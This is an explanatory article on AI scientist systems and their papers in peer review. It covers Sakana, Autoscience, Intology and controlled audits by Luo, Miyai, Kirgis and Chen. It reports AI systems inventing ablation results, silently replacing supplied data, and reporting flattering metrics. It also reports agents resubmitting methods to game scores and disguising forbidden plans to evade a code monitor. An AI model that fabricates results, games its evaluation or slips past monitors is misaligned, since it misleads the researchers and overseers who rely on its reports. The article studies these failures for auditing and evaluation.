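Each company claims a different first. Autoscience calls Carl the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research, Sakana claims the first fully AI-generated paper to pass the review that human scientists go through, and Intology claims the first AI system to pass review independently at a top-ranked conference. Autoscience announced its result before Sakana's became widely known. *Sakana AI claims first fully AI-generated paper passes peer review* (Buntz, 2025) reported Sakana's claim on 15 March, and an editor's note two days later drew attention to Carl. Sakana describes the two efforts as concurrent, and announcing a result days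 or weeks earlier is little evidence that a system was more capable.

The disagreement is mostly about what "fully AI-generated" means. If it means the words and figures in the manuscript, Sakana has the best claim, because nobody edited its paper, while people edited Carl's and Zochi's. If it means the hypothesis, code and experiments, all three companies say their software produced them. If it means the whole process, including deciding that a result is worth submitting, none of the papers qualifies.

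The amount of editing is also a poor measure of how much people contributed to the research. Someone can correct a hundred citations without changing the findings, while abandoning an unpromising experiment changes what the paper is about but doesn't show in the text. Sakana's rule against edits therefore makes it clearer who wrote the text, but it doesn't make the research more autonomous than Carl's.

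### Reviewers who had not agreed to take part

Conference reviewers work without pay because their own papers need reviewers and they want the field to progress. The objection to undisclosed AI submissions is that they use this volunteer work to evaluate a company's product without asking the reviewers. Autoscience's founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building", which is a commercial benefit. Less than a year later, Autoscience had raised $14 million, according to R&D World's *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, and was still calling Carl the first AI system to produce peer-reviewed research.

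Autoscience argues in its defence that legitimate results belong in the public record, whatever their source. It also believes readers should be able to tell AI work from human work. The company withdrew Carl's papers from the ICLR workshops while organisers considered what rules to adopt, and planned to propose a workshop for such research at NeurIPS 2025. Cowan says that submitting the papers contributes to the scientific community.

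Intology similarly argues that people should judge a contribution by its substance. It says it submitted only one paper to ACL partly to avoid overwhelming reviewers, that its human authors take responsibility for the work, and that AI systems belong in the acknowledgements. The forum thread also quotes the company as saying it was discussing with workshop organisers whether and how to present its results. This suggests the organisers knew by then, but it doesn't show that they or the reviewers knew before the review. In its account of the ACL submission, Intology does not mention telling anyone at the conference in advance.

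These answers address publication and credit more than consent. Reviewers have still spent their time on a paper that is withdrawn after review. The best argument for secrecy is that reviewers may judge a paper differently if they know AI wrote it, but Sakana's experiment largely avoided this problem by giving reviewers a general warning and letting them opt out.

Reviewing a handful of papers took little work, perhaps a dozen or two reviews, but the workload could grow quickly. Cowan told Buntz that Autoscience sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read, and that he hopes to run hundreds of thousands of automated researchers. ICLR's requirements for workshop proposals for its 2026 meeting included a policy on the use of language models.

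### What outsiders have checked

Nobody outside the two companies appears to have published an audit of Carl's or Zochi's papers against their code or logs. The tests by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah covered other systems. According to Undark, Shah has proposed that journals and conferences examine the logs and code behind AI-written research. Neither ordinary workshop review nor ACL's review of the paper involves such an examination.

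AI News reports that Autoscience's team reviewed every line of Carl's code and reran the experiments, and that researchers from universities including MIT and Stanford independently verified the research at a hackathon. These checks could have caught hallucinated results and coding errors, but the article does not describe what the visiting researchers had access to or what they found. It also presents the reruns as proof that the findings were not due to chance, which a rerun on the same test data cannot establish.

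A machine-written review posted under the title of Zochi's CS-ReFT paper gives it 2 for soundness, 2 for contribution and 3 for presentation. It is less favourable than the human scores in the forum thread, but it assesses the manuscript and is not an audit. Researchers have also begun to cite the paper as they would any other. *HEFT* (2025) lists it as "Zhou, 2025" among methods for handling several skills. A reader of that citation alone would not learn that an AI system produced the work or that no outside audit of it has been published.

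Intology's system is only partly open. A May 2026 catalogue entry, *Zochi (Intology)* (2026), lists published papers, benchmark code and the code of an earlier version of Zochi, but notes that reproducing the full system depends on closed components. An auditor can check the benchmark code for errors in the reported tests, but cannot find out how many ideas and experiments Zochi tried, how often it fails, or what people changed without the full system and its logs. Readers can't tell from the text whether Zochi or an employee wrote a paragraph, so they also have to trust Intology's account of the human role.

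Intology says its tests use standard, unmodified datasets. This should prevent the system from making a task easier by changing its data. But the company also describes running experiments in parallel across multiple trials, and a fixed test set does not prevent choosing which results to report after seeing them. The catalogue still gives Zochi its highest mark for evaluation because ACL and the workshops accepted its papers. This treats acceptance as a substitute for checking whether data was changed or results were selected, which reviewers had no obvious way to do.

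### Later acceptances and a comparison

In 2026 a paper produced with another system passed review at a main conference. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes software that automated parts of a project on training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard way of calculating how to adjust a network's weights. People thoroughly checked the work and edited the manuscript before submitting it to ALIFE 2026, an artificial life conference, which accepted it for a talk. The team calls the system a tool and the paper the work of human researchers. This claim is more modest than Intology's, although people verified the results and revised the manuscript in both cases.

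The table below compares these papers with The AI Scientist's. It leaves out Agents4Science, a 2025 conference set up for AI-written research.

| System and paper | Venue and bar | Human role | Disclosure before review | Later audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, compositional regularisation | ICLR 2025 workshop; 70% acceptance rate; scores 6, 7, 6; no meta-review | Chose the topic, idea and manuscript; no edits | Organisers knew; reviewers knew that some papers might be AI-generated | By its makers, with the code; found data leakage |
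| Carl, short papers | ICLR 2025 Tiny Papers track; average recommendation to reject, according to Sakana | Stop signals, citations and formatting; related work and language for the first paper | Reviewers did not know | Company's own checks and a hackathon; no known outside audit |
| Carl, full-length paper | ICLR 2025 workshop | Edits to citations and formatting, according to Autoscience | No known notice | No known outside audit |
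| Zochi, CS-ReFT and *Siege* | ICLR 2025 workshops; Intology puts typical acceptance at 60–70% | Unclear; human authors on the CS-ReFT paper | No known notice | No known outside audit |
| Zochi, *Tempest* | ACL 2025 main conference; about 20% acceptance rate; meta-review score 4 | Research area, figures, minor corrections, verification, reply to reviewers | No known notice | Company's own checks; no known outside audit |
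| The Agentic Scientist, training without backpropagation | ALIFE 2026 main conference talk | Verification and manuscript edits; research with the system as a tool | Unclear what reviewers knew | Team's own checks; no known outside audit |

The table omits any AI-written papers that researchers submitted without ever disclosing the AI system's role. Developers of these systems also have more reason to announce acceptances than rejections. The number of known acceptances therefore doesn't measure how often AI-written papers pass review.

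## What researchers found when they ran the systems themselves

Outsiders cannot inspect Carl's or Zochi's logs, but they can run an open system, or build a similar one, and keep everything it produces, including crashed experiments and discarded drafts. This lets them estimate how often the system fails, which they cannot do from the papers a company chooses to submit. But they also choose the topic, the starting code and the budget, so some failures may be due to their choices.

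### Crashed experiments and invented numbers

In an early trial, described in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used version 1 of The AI Scientist with GPT-4o to research recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy such software uses. An undergraduate on the team wrote the starting program, which trained a simple model to predict film ratings from one small standard dataset. The team supplied two ideas as examples, and the system generated ten more.

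Five of the twelve experiments failed because the system could not fix its own coding errors. It often cycled through faulty versions of the same code. When the code ran, it stayed close to the starting program. The first revision lengthened the code by about 8% on average, and later ones added much less. The seven successful experiments each led to a manuscript, and four of these contained wrong or invented numbers. Some manuscripts were missing figures or sections, and one of these had the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

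These rates are rough. Five failures in twelve runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 72%. Even that range assumes the experiments were independent, but they shared one dataset and one starting program. Beel and colleagues acknowledge that using a single topic and template limits how far their findings generalise.

One manuscript claimed that its algorithm was more energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds and predictions had become more accurate, although memory use had risen. Timings on the same computer can easily vary by that 0.9% between runs, and the manuscript included no confidence interval or significance test. Even if the saving was real, a 0.9% increase in average power would cancel it, since energy is average power multiplied by time, and heavier memory use could contribute to such an increase. The better accuracy didn't support the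 claim either, because methods that save computation usually lose a little accuracy and the manuscript didn't explain the improvement.

A careful reviewer could find all of this in the text, but a fault in another experiment was harder to see. That experiment concerned cross-validation, which estimates how well a method works by repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The usual version, k-fold, repeats this a fixed number of times. A recent variant called e-fold, one of the two ideas the team had supplied, adjusts the number to save energy. The system's plan was to try 2, 3, 4 and 5 repetitions, but its code kept the number at 2 throughout. It also failed to rerun k-fold for comparison, which made e-fold look more accurate. Beel and colleagues point out that e-fold cannot be more accurate, because by design it can only save energy. A specialist might therefore have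 distrusted the result, but would have needed the code to find out what went wrong.

The system labelled all twelve ideas as novel. One was micro-batching, which is an established training technique. Another was e-fold cross-validation, even though the database the system searched contained papers using that exact name.

The seven manuscripts cost $42 in GPT-4o fees, or $6 each. Beel and colleagues consider Sakana's figure of about $15 realistic for more demanding experiments. Each manuscript also took about 3.5 hours of human work, not counting installation. Paying an expert for even an hour to compare such a manuscript with its code will usually cost more than the model fees.

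### Experiments that exist only in the text

Newer coding tools removed many of the crashes. A University of Tokyo team built Jr. AI Scientist, which starts with a published paper and its code and tries to improve the method, as a new student might at a supervisor's request. The system used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the code and the writing (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025, *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*). The team generated six manuscripts from each of three published papers. For each set of six, an author who knew the original paper well chose the best one after examining the text, results and code.

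The team then checked the three selected manuscripts against the code and experimental records. It found no references to non-existent papers and no leakage of test data. But the extensions of two of the original papers described side experiments that the system had never run, although its instructions forbade reporting non-existent results. Sakana's team had found the same kind of fault in its paper on calibration, which discussed a correction that the code never applied.

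During development, Miyai and colleagues also found that criticism can produce such passages. An automated reviewer read each draft, and the writing software revised it in response. When the reviewer asked for more thorough ablations, the software often invented them, and the review score went up. Telling the software not to invent data did not solve the problem. Giving it a well-organised summary of every real experiment and its outcome helped more, but some invented material remained. A plausible explanation is that the model writes what a paper of this kind normally contains at that point, and is more likely to make something up when it has no real result to report.

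Invented results are harder to spot in ablations and analyses than in main results. A paper's main result usually appears beside a published score for an earlier method, which specialists may know, and the whole argument depends on it. An ablation has no published counterpart, since nobody else has removed that component from that method. Readers also know roughly what score to expect, so if the earlier method scores 90.5 and the full new one 92.0, a score of 91.3 with one component removed will look normal. A language model that has learned from thousands of papers can easily produce such a number. Some analyses are a single sentence, such as a claim that the method was stable across different settings, with no table for readers to check.

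A reviewer may reject a paper over a doubtful main result, but has less reason to examine each ablation, because the conclusion would usually hold if one were removed. But ablations are often a paper's main evidence about why the method works. Without them, a reader knows only that one program scored higher than another.

Review scores did not identify the manuscripts with fewer fabrications. Miyai and colleagues rated all eighteen with DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers. For one of the three original papers, the manuscript they selected scored 6, while others scored 6.25 and 6.50. In this small comparison, the higher-scoring manuscripts were found to contain more invented numbers and claims.

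### A real gain from an invalid test

Some false improvements involve no fabrication. One of Jr. AI Scientist's tasks was to distinguish images in known categories from images in unfamiliar ones. The field's standard test program feeds images to the method in batches that are either all familiar or all unfamiliar. The system repeatedly wrote code that adjusted each image's score using statistics from the rest of its batch. Since every image in a batch has the same correct answer, those statistics reveal that answer. It is like judging whether someone is a child from the average height in the room, when children and adults are in separate rooms.

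The improvement in scores was real, and an auditor who reran the code would reproduce it. A method section could also describe the adjustment accurately. The gain would disappear only when images arrived one at a time or in mixed batches, as they do in practice. Miyai and colleagues write that specialists would spot the error immediately, but they expect it to persist as coding models improve, because the code does what the programmer intended. The error comes from not knowing how researchers in the field set up their tests.

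The system's goal makes such errors more likely. It could revise its code for up to 50 rounds and stopped once it beat the original method. A change that makes no real difference has roughly an even chance of scoring slightly higher on any one test, so the system can reach its goal without finding anything useful. The team acknowledges that some of the improvements may have been luck.

### Testing claims against chance

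Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) did a similar check in medicine on KOSMOS, an AI scientist system that searches the literature and analyses existing data. In *When AI Does Science*, they rebuilt its analyses of three radiation biology datasets, but they do not name the language models it used. For each claim about particular genes, they measured how often randomly chosen genes would do at least as well. This is a simple null model, a description of what the data would look like if the chosen genes were nothing special.

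| KOSMOS's claim | Data | Result | Random genes that did as well | Verdict of Nusrat and Nusrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA damage response genes predicts how strongly the p53 gene network reacts to radiation | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% of five-gene sets | Refuted |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses one group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% of genes | Not supported |
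| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% of genes | Supported |
| A 12-gene signature predicts recurrence of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613; hazard ratio of 2.46 | 1.66% of signatures on concordance; 37.4% on hazard ratio | Ambiguous |

Four cell lines are too few to confirm or rule out the first claim, so "refuted" is too strong. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 ways, and 18 of those rankings (75%) give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.40. Nusrat and Nusrat found almost exactly the same share with random genes. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would occur by chance 8.3% of the time (2 of the 24 rankings), which misses the usual 5% threshold. The stronger criticism is that KOSMOS presented a discovery from data that could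 not have established one.

The support for CDO1 is weaker than the table suggests, for a different reason. A single gene chosen in advance would have a 0.39% chance of doing so well. But in a dataset of 20,000 genes, about 78 would do at least as well, and a system that looks through the data first can pick one of them. Nusrat and Nusrat tested the claim on the same data KOSMOS had analysed, a limitation they acknowledge. But KOSMOS also drew on the literature, which may have given it good reasons to choose CDO1. Measurements from other cell lines would help show which explanation is right.

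The 12-gene signature had mixed results against random signatures, doing better on concordance than on the hazard ratio. Concordance is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher risk score relapses first. Guessing would score 0.5, and the signature scored 0.613, a modest success that few random signatures matched. The hazard ratio measures how much the risk of recurrence rises with each unit of the score, and more than a third of random signatures had an effect at least as large. Concordance is the fairer comparison because the size of a hazard ratio depends on how widely the score varies between patients, and the study describes no step to put the different signatures on a common scale.

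These tests take few resources and require only KOSMOS's claims and the public data, not its logs. They show whether a pattern stands out from chance, but not whether the explanation for it is correct.

### Right results with wrong explanations

*Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) studied this problem with a physics simulation in which muons and electrons pass near a light detector in ice and produce flashes. The task was to work out whether the photons' arrival times show which kind of particle produced a flash. Eulig ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on it 20 times and two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, four times each.

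In 4 of the 20 Opus runs and 3 of the 8 Gemini runs, the model's result held under the conditions it had tested, but the model justified it with physics that its own data contradicted or with a rule that failed at other distances. Three of the four Opus cases came from the five runs with an open-ended prompt, and all three contained the same mistake. In these runs, Opus measured the fraction of an event's photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of the event's total duration. When the particle passed 10 metres from the detector, this fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, so it separated them well. Opus concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light.

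The data show the opposite. In a fixed window of one nanosecond after the first photon, muons had 37% of their photons and electrons only 17%. The original measure was misleading because electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a few late ones. If photons arrive evenly over 10 nanoseconds, the first quarter of that period lasts 2.5 nanoseconds and contains a quarter of them. If one more photon arrives at 100 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 25 nanoseconds and contains every photon except the late one, even though the burst is no sharper. At 25 metres, where both particles produce only a few photons per event, the difference vanished.

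None of the three runs calculated the fixed-window fraction, although the data for it were available. When Eulig supplied the formula and the physics behind it, the model applied it correctly in all five Opus runs and detected that it became unreliable at 25 metres. The model could therefore do the right analysis but didn't find it by itself.

Another five runs began with a false statement about which particle has more early light, and all five rejected it based on the evidence. One of them then chose a different measure and justified the choice by citing a natural spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds in muon arrival times, although the spread in its own data was 6.7 nanoseconds. A model that corrects someone else's error can therefore still fail to check its own explanation. A prescribed five-step procedure, which included asking what could be wrong, eliminated the problem in five Opus runs but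 not in the two Gemini runs that used it.

Eulig proposes a check that takes few resources: use the explanation to predict what will happen under a condition the model did not use as evidence, then test the prediction. This would have caught four of the seven cases. To catch the other three, all open-ended Opus cases, the auditor had to calculate the fixed-window fraction, and so had to know already that it was the better measure. Eulig alone classified the runs and designed both checks afterward, so the detection rate on new cases could be lower. The study covers a single simulation and shows that the fault occurs in these models, but not how common it is.

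### Open questions compared with measurable goals

Two trials from the summer of 2026 used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and had very different results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the model the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so it could not have found the answers online or learned them in training. The original authors then graded the model's papers as conference reviewers would.

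One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables, such as TabPFN, has changed in character. For each question, software agents running on Opus 4.8 had five days, $3,000 of model use, graphics processors for experiments and web access. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that crashed. People extended the deadline by a day, fixed one fault in the surrounding software and asked for a more readable rewrite, but did none of the research engineering. This surprised the team's collaborators. Of the eleven who answered a question about it beforehand, nine had expected an endless loop of errors.

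The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. The problems began when those ideas first ran into difficulty. In the TabPFN run, the agent abandoned six approaches within fourteen hours after small tests, mostly on artificially altered data. With more than 100 hours left, it set out to argue that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original TabPFN study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail. In the personas run, the agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

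The agents also had a separate copy of the model review their drafts, giving it only the PDF. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents spent less than half of the money they had for model use.

Two rejections are limited evidence, for several reasons. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on approaches of their own, which may have made them less receptive to others. No human group attempted the same questions in six days for comparison. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate by itself. The papers were judged by the standard of a main conference,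 so the rejections are compatible with Opus 4.8 writing better papers than the 2024 model whose work passed at a workshop. The team repeated the TabPFN task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding software and found much the same weaknesses, although this time the agent tested its ideas on data with a real-world change.

The other trial came from Anthropic and gave the model a target that software could measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten undesirable behaviours of language models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Teams of five Opus 4.8 agents had up to 48 hours to devise training methods that reduced one behaviour in a small model. Each attempt trained for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks,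 calculating for each one how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would have an ordinary average of 40% but a geometric mean of zero, so the agents had to make progress on every benchmark. They never saw the test examples, and the program disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

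The best-scoring method improved on the untrained model for all ten behaviours on a new benchmark that the agents had neither seen nor optimised for. This is good evidence that the methods worked, at least on tests of this kind, because gains due to chance on the original benchmarks would not usually carry over to a new one.

The comparison with people is less conclusive. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150. If 150 equally good methods had independent, normally distributed errors in their scores, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high. Chen and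 colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

Their procedure blocked several of the faults found in earlier trials. Before each experiment, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method and its motivation, and it could not change the text after seeing the result. One automated monitor checked the code for forbidden data, and another rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description.

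Even so, a later check marked 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result. Opus 4.8 also made the final judgement about cheating, so it was checking its own work, and the true rate may be higher than 2.4%.

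The two trials used the same model, so the most likely explanation for their different results is the difference between the tasks. In Anthropic's study, people had already decided what counted as success, built the tests and ruled out the obvious shortcuts. In the other trial, the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and they failed to do this well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from May 2026, argues that in research where nobody can easily make such judgements, errors could escape both humans and AI systems and leave people falsely confident in the result. Its argument is about future research programmes, and the NeurIPS questions were an easier case because specialists who had worked on them for months could tell that the answers were poor.

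### Which faults newer models have reduced

The systems have improved most clearly at getting experiments to run. GPT-4o failed on five of twelve small changes to a program an undergraduate had prepared, while Opus 4.8 managed days of work on several machines with almost no technical help. Literature reviews have also improved. The manuscripts from the 2025 trial had a median of five references. The two NeurIPS-style papers had 36 and 16, still fewer than the 69 and 52 works the original authors cited.

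Invented results seem to have become rarer in finished papers. Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in either paper. A subordinate agent reported false results five times, but the coordinating agent caught the error each time because it had been instructed to double-check. Two papers are a small sample, however. If four in seven manuscripts still contained wrong or invented numbers, as in the trial with GPT-4o, two clean papers in a row would occur about 18% of the time ($(3/7)^2$).

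Besides using a newer model, the later trial allowed thousands of dollars per paper instead of $6 and used more elaborate software. In test runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, the literature reviews were poor and the writing was much worse. A cheap run of a new model may therefore produce results more like the older ones.

Presentation has improved less than one might expect. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so they would have been rejected without review. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the original had fifteen.

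Most of the remaining faults concern what an experiment can show. Opus 4.8 drew broad conclusions from small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and Opus 4.6 explained real patterns with incorrect physics. Agents also still sometimes exploit chance when their goal is a higher score, as the resubmissions in Anthropic's study show. Controlled tests measure how often such hidden flaws occur better than trials with a handful of papers do.

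Researchers have started to automatically compare papers with their code. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit that reruns the code to verify the reported score, checks the references, looks for violations of the task's rules and compares the method section with the program. *Beyond the Text* (2026) presents ReAgent, a tool that reads a project's files and runs its code to look for mismatches with the paper's claims. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports an audit of one generated article that found no substantive mismatch in names, settings, citations, reported scores or figure placement, but adds that this audit does not replace a separate audit of the claims.

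The TabPFN paper shows why that separate audit is necessary. Its agent supplied code to reproduce every result, and the log review found nothing misreported, so the paper might well pass a comparison of text and code. Its main fault was concluding from a few failed detectors that no such detector could work. The agent's own reviewer had objected to this inference, but the agent submitted the paper anyway.

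## Controlled tests of hidden flaws and of an auditor's ability to find them

People who run an AI scientist system and then study its output must look for faults without knowing which ones it contains. In a controlled test, researchers design the task so that they know beforehand what honest work can achieve, and some faults then show up in the results. Luo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran the most detailed test of this kind. They examined Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist. Agent Laboratory, an open system that the chip company AMD developed with Johns Hopkins University, is meant to assist researchers but can also work without them.

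They looked for four flaws: a preference for easy benchmarks, data leakage, reporting only the more favorable metric, and post-hoc selection bias. They then tested how well a language model could find these flaws with and without the code and logs. Both systems ran on their default models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code for The AI Scientist because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available. The tests therefore used models much less capable than those of 2026.

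### A task that no model could have seen before

The task, Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, is to label rows of symbols "accept" or "reject". Each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A row is accepted only if it meets every condition in a hidden rule. A condition can concern how often a shape occurs, which colour is at a certain position, whether a count is odd or even, or which of two shapes comes first. For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. A row with five squares would then be rejected even if it met the other two conditions. The AI scientist system receives labelled rows and has to develop a program that learns to classify new ones.

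Luo and colleagues invented the task because language models learn from much of the public web. On a well-known dataset, a system could score highly because its model remembers the answers or a published solution. The data and rules in this task were new, so a good score had to come from the experiments. Inventing the data also ruled out popularity as a reason for choosing an easy benchmark, whereas a system might choose an easy public one only because everyone else uses it.

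The drawback is that the task has no literature and no conventions for testing a method. Systems may therefore make more arbitrary choices than they would in an established field, where their models' training data includes examples of how other people test methods.

### Which benchmarks the systems chose

Researchers usually test a new method on a few available benchmarks, and they can make it look better by choosing easy ones. To see whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. Harder datasets had a more complex rule, more kinds of symbol or longer rows. They gave the datasets random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked the system to choose four. Next to each name they put a made-up best-known score, which was higher for easier datasets. In a second version of the prompt, they left these scores out.

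The AI Scientist generated 1,000 research ideas with each version. The table shows how difficult the chosen benchmarks were.

| Share of choices at each difficulty | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without best-known scores | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| Prompt with best-known scores | 47.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 15.9% |

Without the scores, the system had only meaningless names to go on, so the even spread confirms that the test was fair but is not evidence about the system's judgement. With the scores, the share of easy benchmarks rose from 18.0% to 47.1%. These figures come from a minority of the ideas, because only 308 ideas without scores and 350 with scores named any benchmarks, although the prompt had asked for them.

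It is less clear that the preference was self-serving. A high best-known score suggests an easy dataset, but it also leaves little room for improvement: a new method can beat a record of 95% by at most five points. The prompt required the system to demonstrate improvements over the best-known scores, and datasets with low records would have allowed larger ones. The prompt also required a justification based partly on how the benchmarks suited the algorithm's strengths, which comes close to inviting a favourable choice. Whatever the reason, a paper based on these ideas would test its method mostly on easy data, and a reader who saw only the four chosen datasets might not notice.

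Agent Laboratory instead tended to take the first four benchmarks on the list. It did so in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it chose benchmarks, although there were 4,845 possible sets of four. Removing the best-known scores made almost no difference (79.6%). The list was in random order, so this didn't favour easy datasets. Outside the experiment, though, lists often run from the oldest or most popular dataset to the newest, and taking the first four from such a list would skew the results.

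### Scores that were too good to be true

For the leakage test, Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the accept/reject labels, either in the validation and test data only or in the training data as well. They did not tell the systems about the changes.

Suppose a program classifies a share $a$ of rows correctly according to the true rule, and a share $q$ of the test labels is flipped. The program agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong, so its expected score is

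$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q.$$

With $q = 0.3$, this is $0.3 + 0.4a$. Even a program that has learned the rule perfectly ($a = 1$) has an expected score of only 70%. Chance adds little, because a score near 70% on 10,000 test rows has a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points. An honest program might reach 71%, but it will not reach 80%, because that would require information about which labels had been flipped, and only the test labels contain that information.

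The prompt gave this ceiling as the best-known score and asked the systems to beat it, which put them under pressure to do what no honest method could reliably do.

In 15 of 20 runs, The AI Scientist stayed at or below the ceiling. The other five went above it:

| Labels flipped | Ceiling | Reported test accuracy above the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 80.30%, 100%, 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 97.48%, 100% |

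Luo and colleagues looked for the cause and found that the system had replaced the supplied data in all five runs, either with a smaller sample or with new data it generated itself. The prompt had included a script for loading the full dataset. Some of the resulting papers did not mention the replacement. The researchers did not find the leakage they had designed the test to detect.

The scores at or near 100% probably came from data the system generated itself. If it wrote its own rule and labels, none of the labels would be flipped and the accuracy ceiling would not apply. A smaller random sample of the supplied data is unlikely to explain these scores, because about 30% of its labels would still be wrong. Even with only 20 test rows, a perfect program would match every label less than 0.1% of the time ($0.7^{20}$). The 80.30% score is close enough to the ceiling that it could be luck.

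Agent Laboratory exceeded the ceiling once, scoring 71% where the limit was 70%. It had tested on only part of the data, so the extra point could easily have been due to chance. In another run it generated a synthetic dataset and reported 66%, which was below the ceiling, so the problem could not be detected from the score alone. The reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping. Neither paper disclosed the change.

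That 66% suggests that the systems sometimes replace data for convenience, and that inflated scores are a side effect. *Beyond Execution* (2026), which proposes a tool for auditing automated experiments, warns more generally that when an experiment is hard to run, an agent may silently use less data, fewer training steps or even random weights. The motive makes little difference to a reader, because the paper still reports a result on data that the system did not use.

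A noise ceiling is also more useful to experimenters than to auditors. Nobody knows the highest score a method can legitimately reach on a real research problem, so a reviewer who sees 100% on an unfamiliar symbolic task may conclude that the method works. The code is more reliable evidence because it shows which data the program loaded.

### How much the finding of no peeking means

Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system peeked at the test data during training. Their test could detect gross leakage, such as training on the test rows, but a weak method could have gained several points by peeking and still stayed below the ceiling. For example, a program that had learned the rule well enough to score about 60% without peeking could reach 68% by peeking and not be flagged.

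The test can also barely detect post-hoc selection. If a system tried twenty equally good variants on 10,000 test rows and reported the best, the score would rise by only about 0.9 percentage points on average, and a result of 70.9% against a ceiling of 70% would not look suspicious.

Summaries of the study, including some by its own team, often omit this null finding. The paper's conclusion cites empirical evidence for all four flaws, although the experiments found neither the leakage they tested for nor deliberate misuse of metrics. In the talk *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, Kasirzadeh (2025) said that the systems do peek at test data. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) also lists data leakage among the failures that the study identified. The detailed results are more reliable than these summaries, and they show that the systems replaced data without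 disclosing it.

### Which measure of success the systems reported

Researchers can also flatter a method by calculating several measures of success and reporting the best. Testing for this requires measures that are equally reasonable but give different scores. Luo and colleagues invented two. Shape-weighted accuracy gives more weight to rows with many different shapes:

$$\text{SWA} = \frac{\sum_i C_s(S_i)\,\mathbb{1}(y_i = \hat{y}_i)}{\sum_i C_s(S_i)}$$

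Here $C_s(S_i)$ is the number of different shapes in row $S_i$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the predicted label $\hat{y}_i$ matches the given label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) is the same but counts colours instead of shapes.

They then flipped 30% of the test labels among rows that contained all four shapes, which lowers the shape-weighted score more than the colour-weighted one. With a simple reference program, the shape-weighted score fell to 68.0%, while the colour-weighted score was 71.5%. Flipping labels among rows with all four colours had the opposite effect (66.6% for shapes, 61.6% for colours). A system that hid unfavourable results would report only the colour-weighted score after the shape flips, and only the shape-weighted score after the colour flips.

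Agent Laboratory's choice of measures mostly followed their order in the prompt. When the prompt mentioned the shape-weighted measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the better one. When the colour-weighted measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three, it reported only the shape-weighted score, which was the more flattering one each time. Three runs picked at random from the 20 would all have favoured the shape-weighted score about 11% of the time, so this is at most weak evidence that Agent Laboratory selected the more flattering result.

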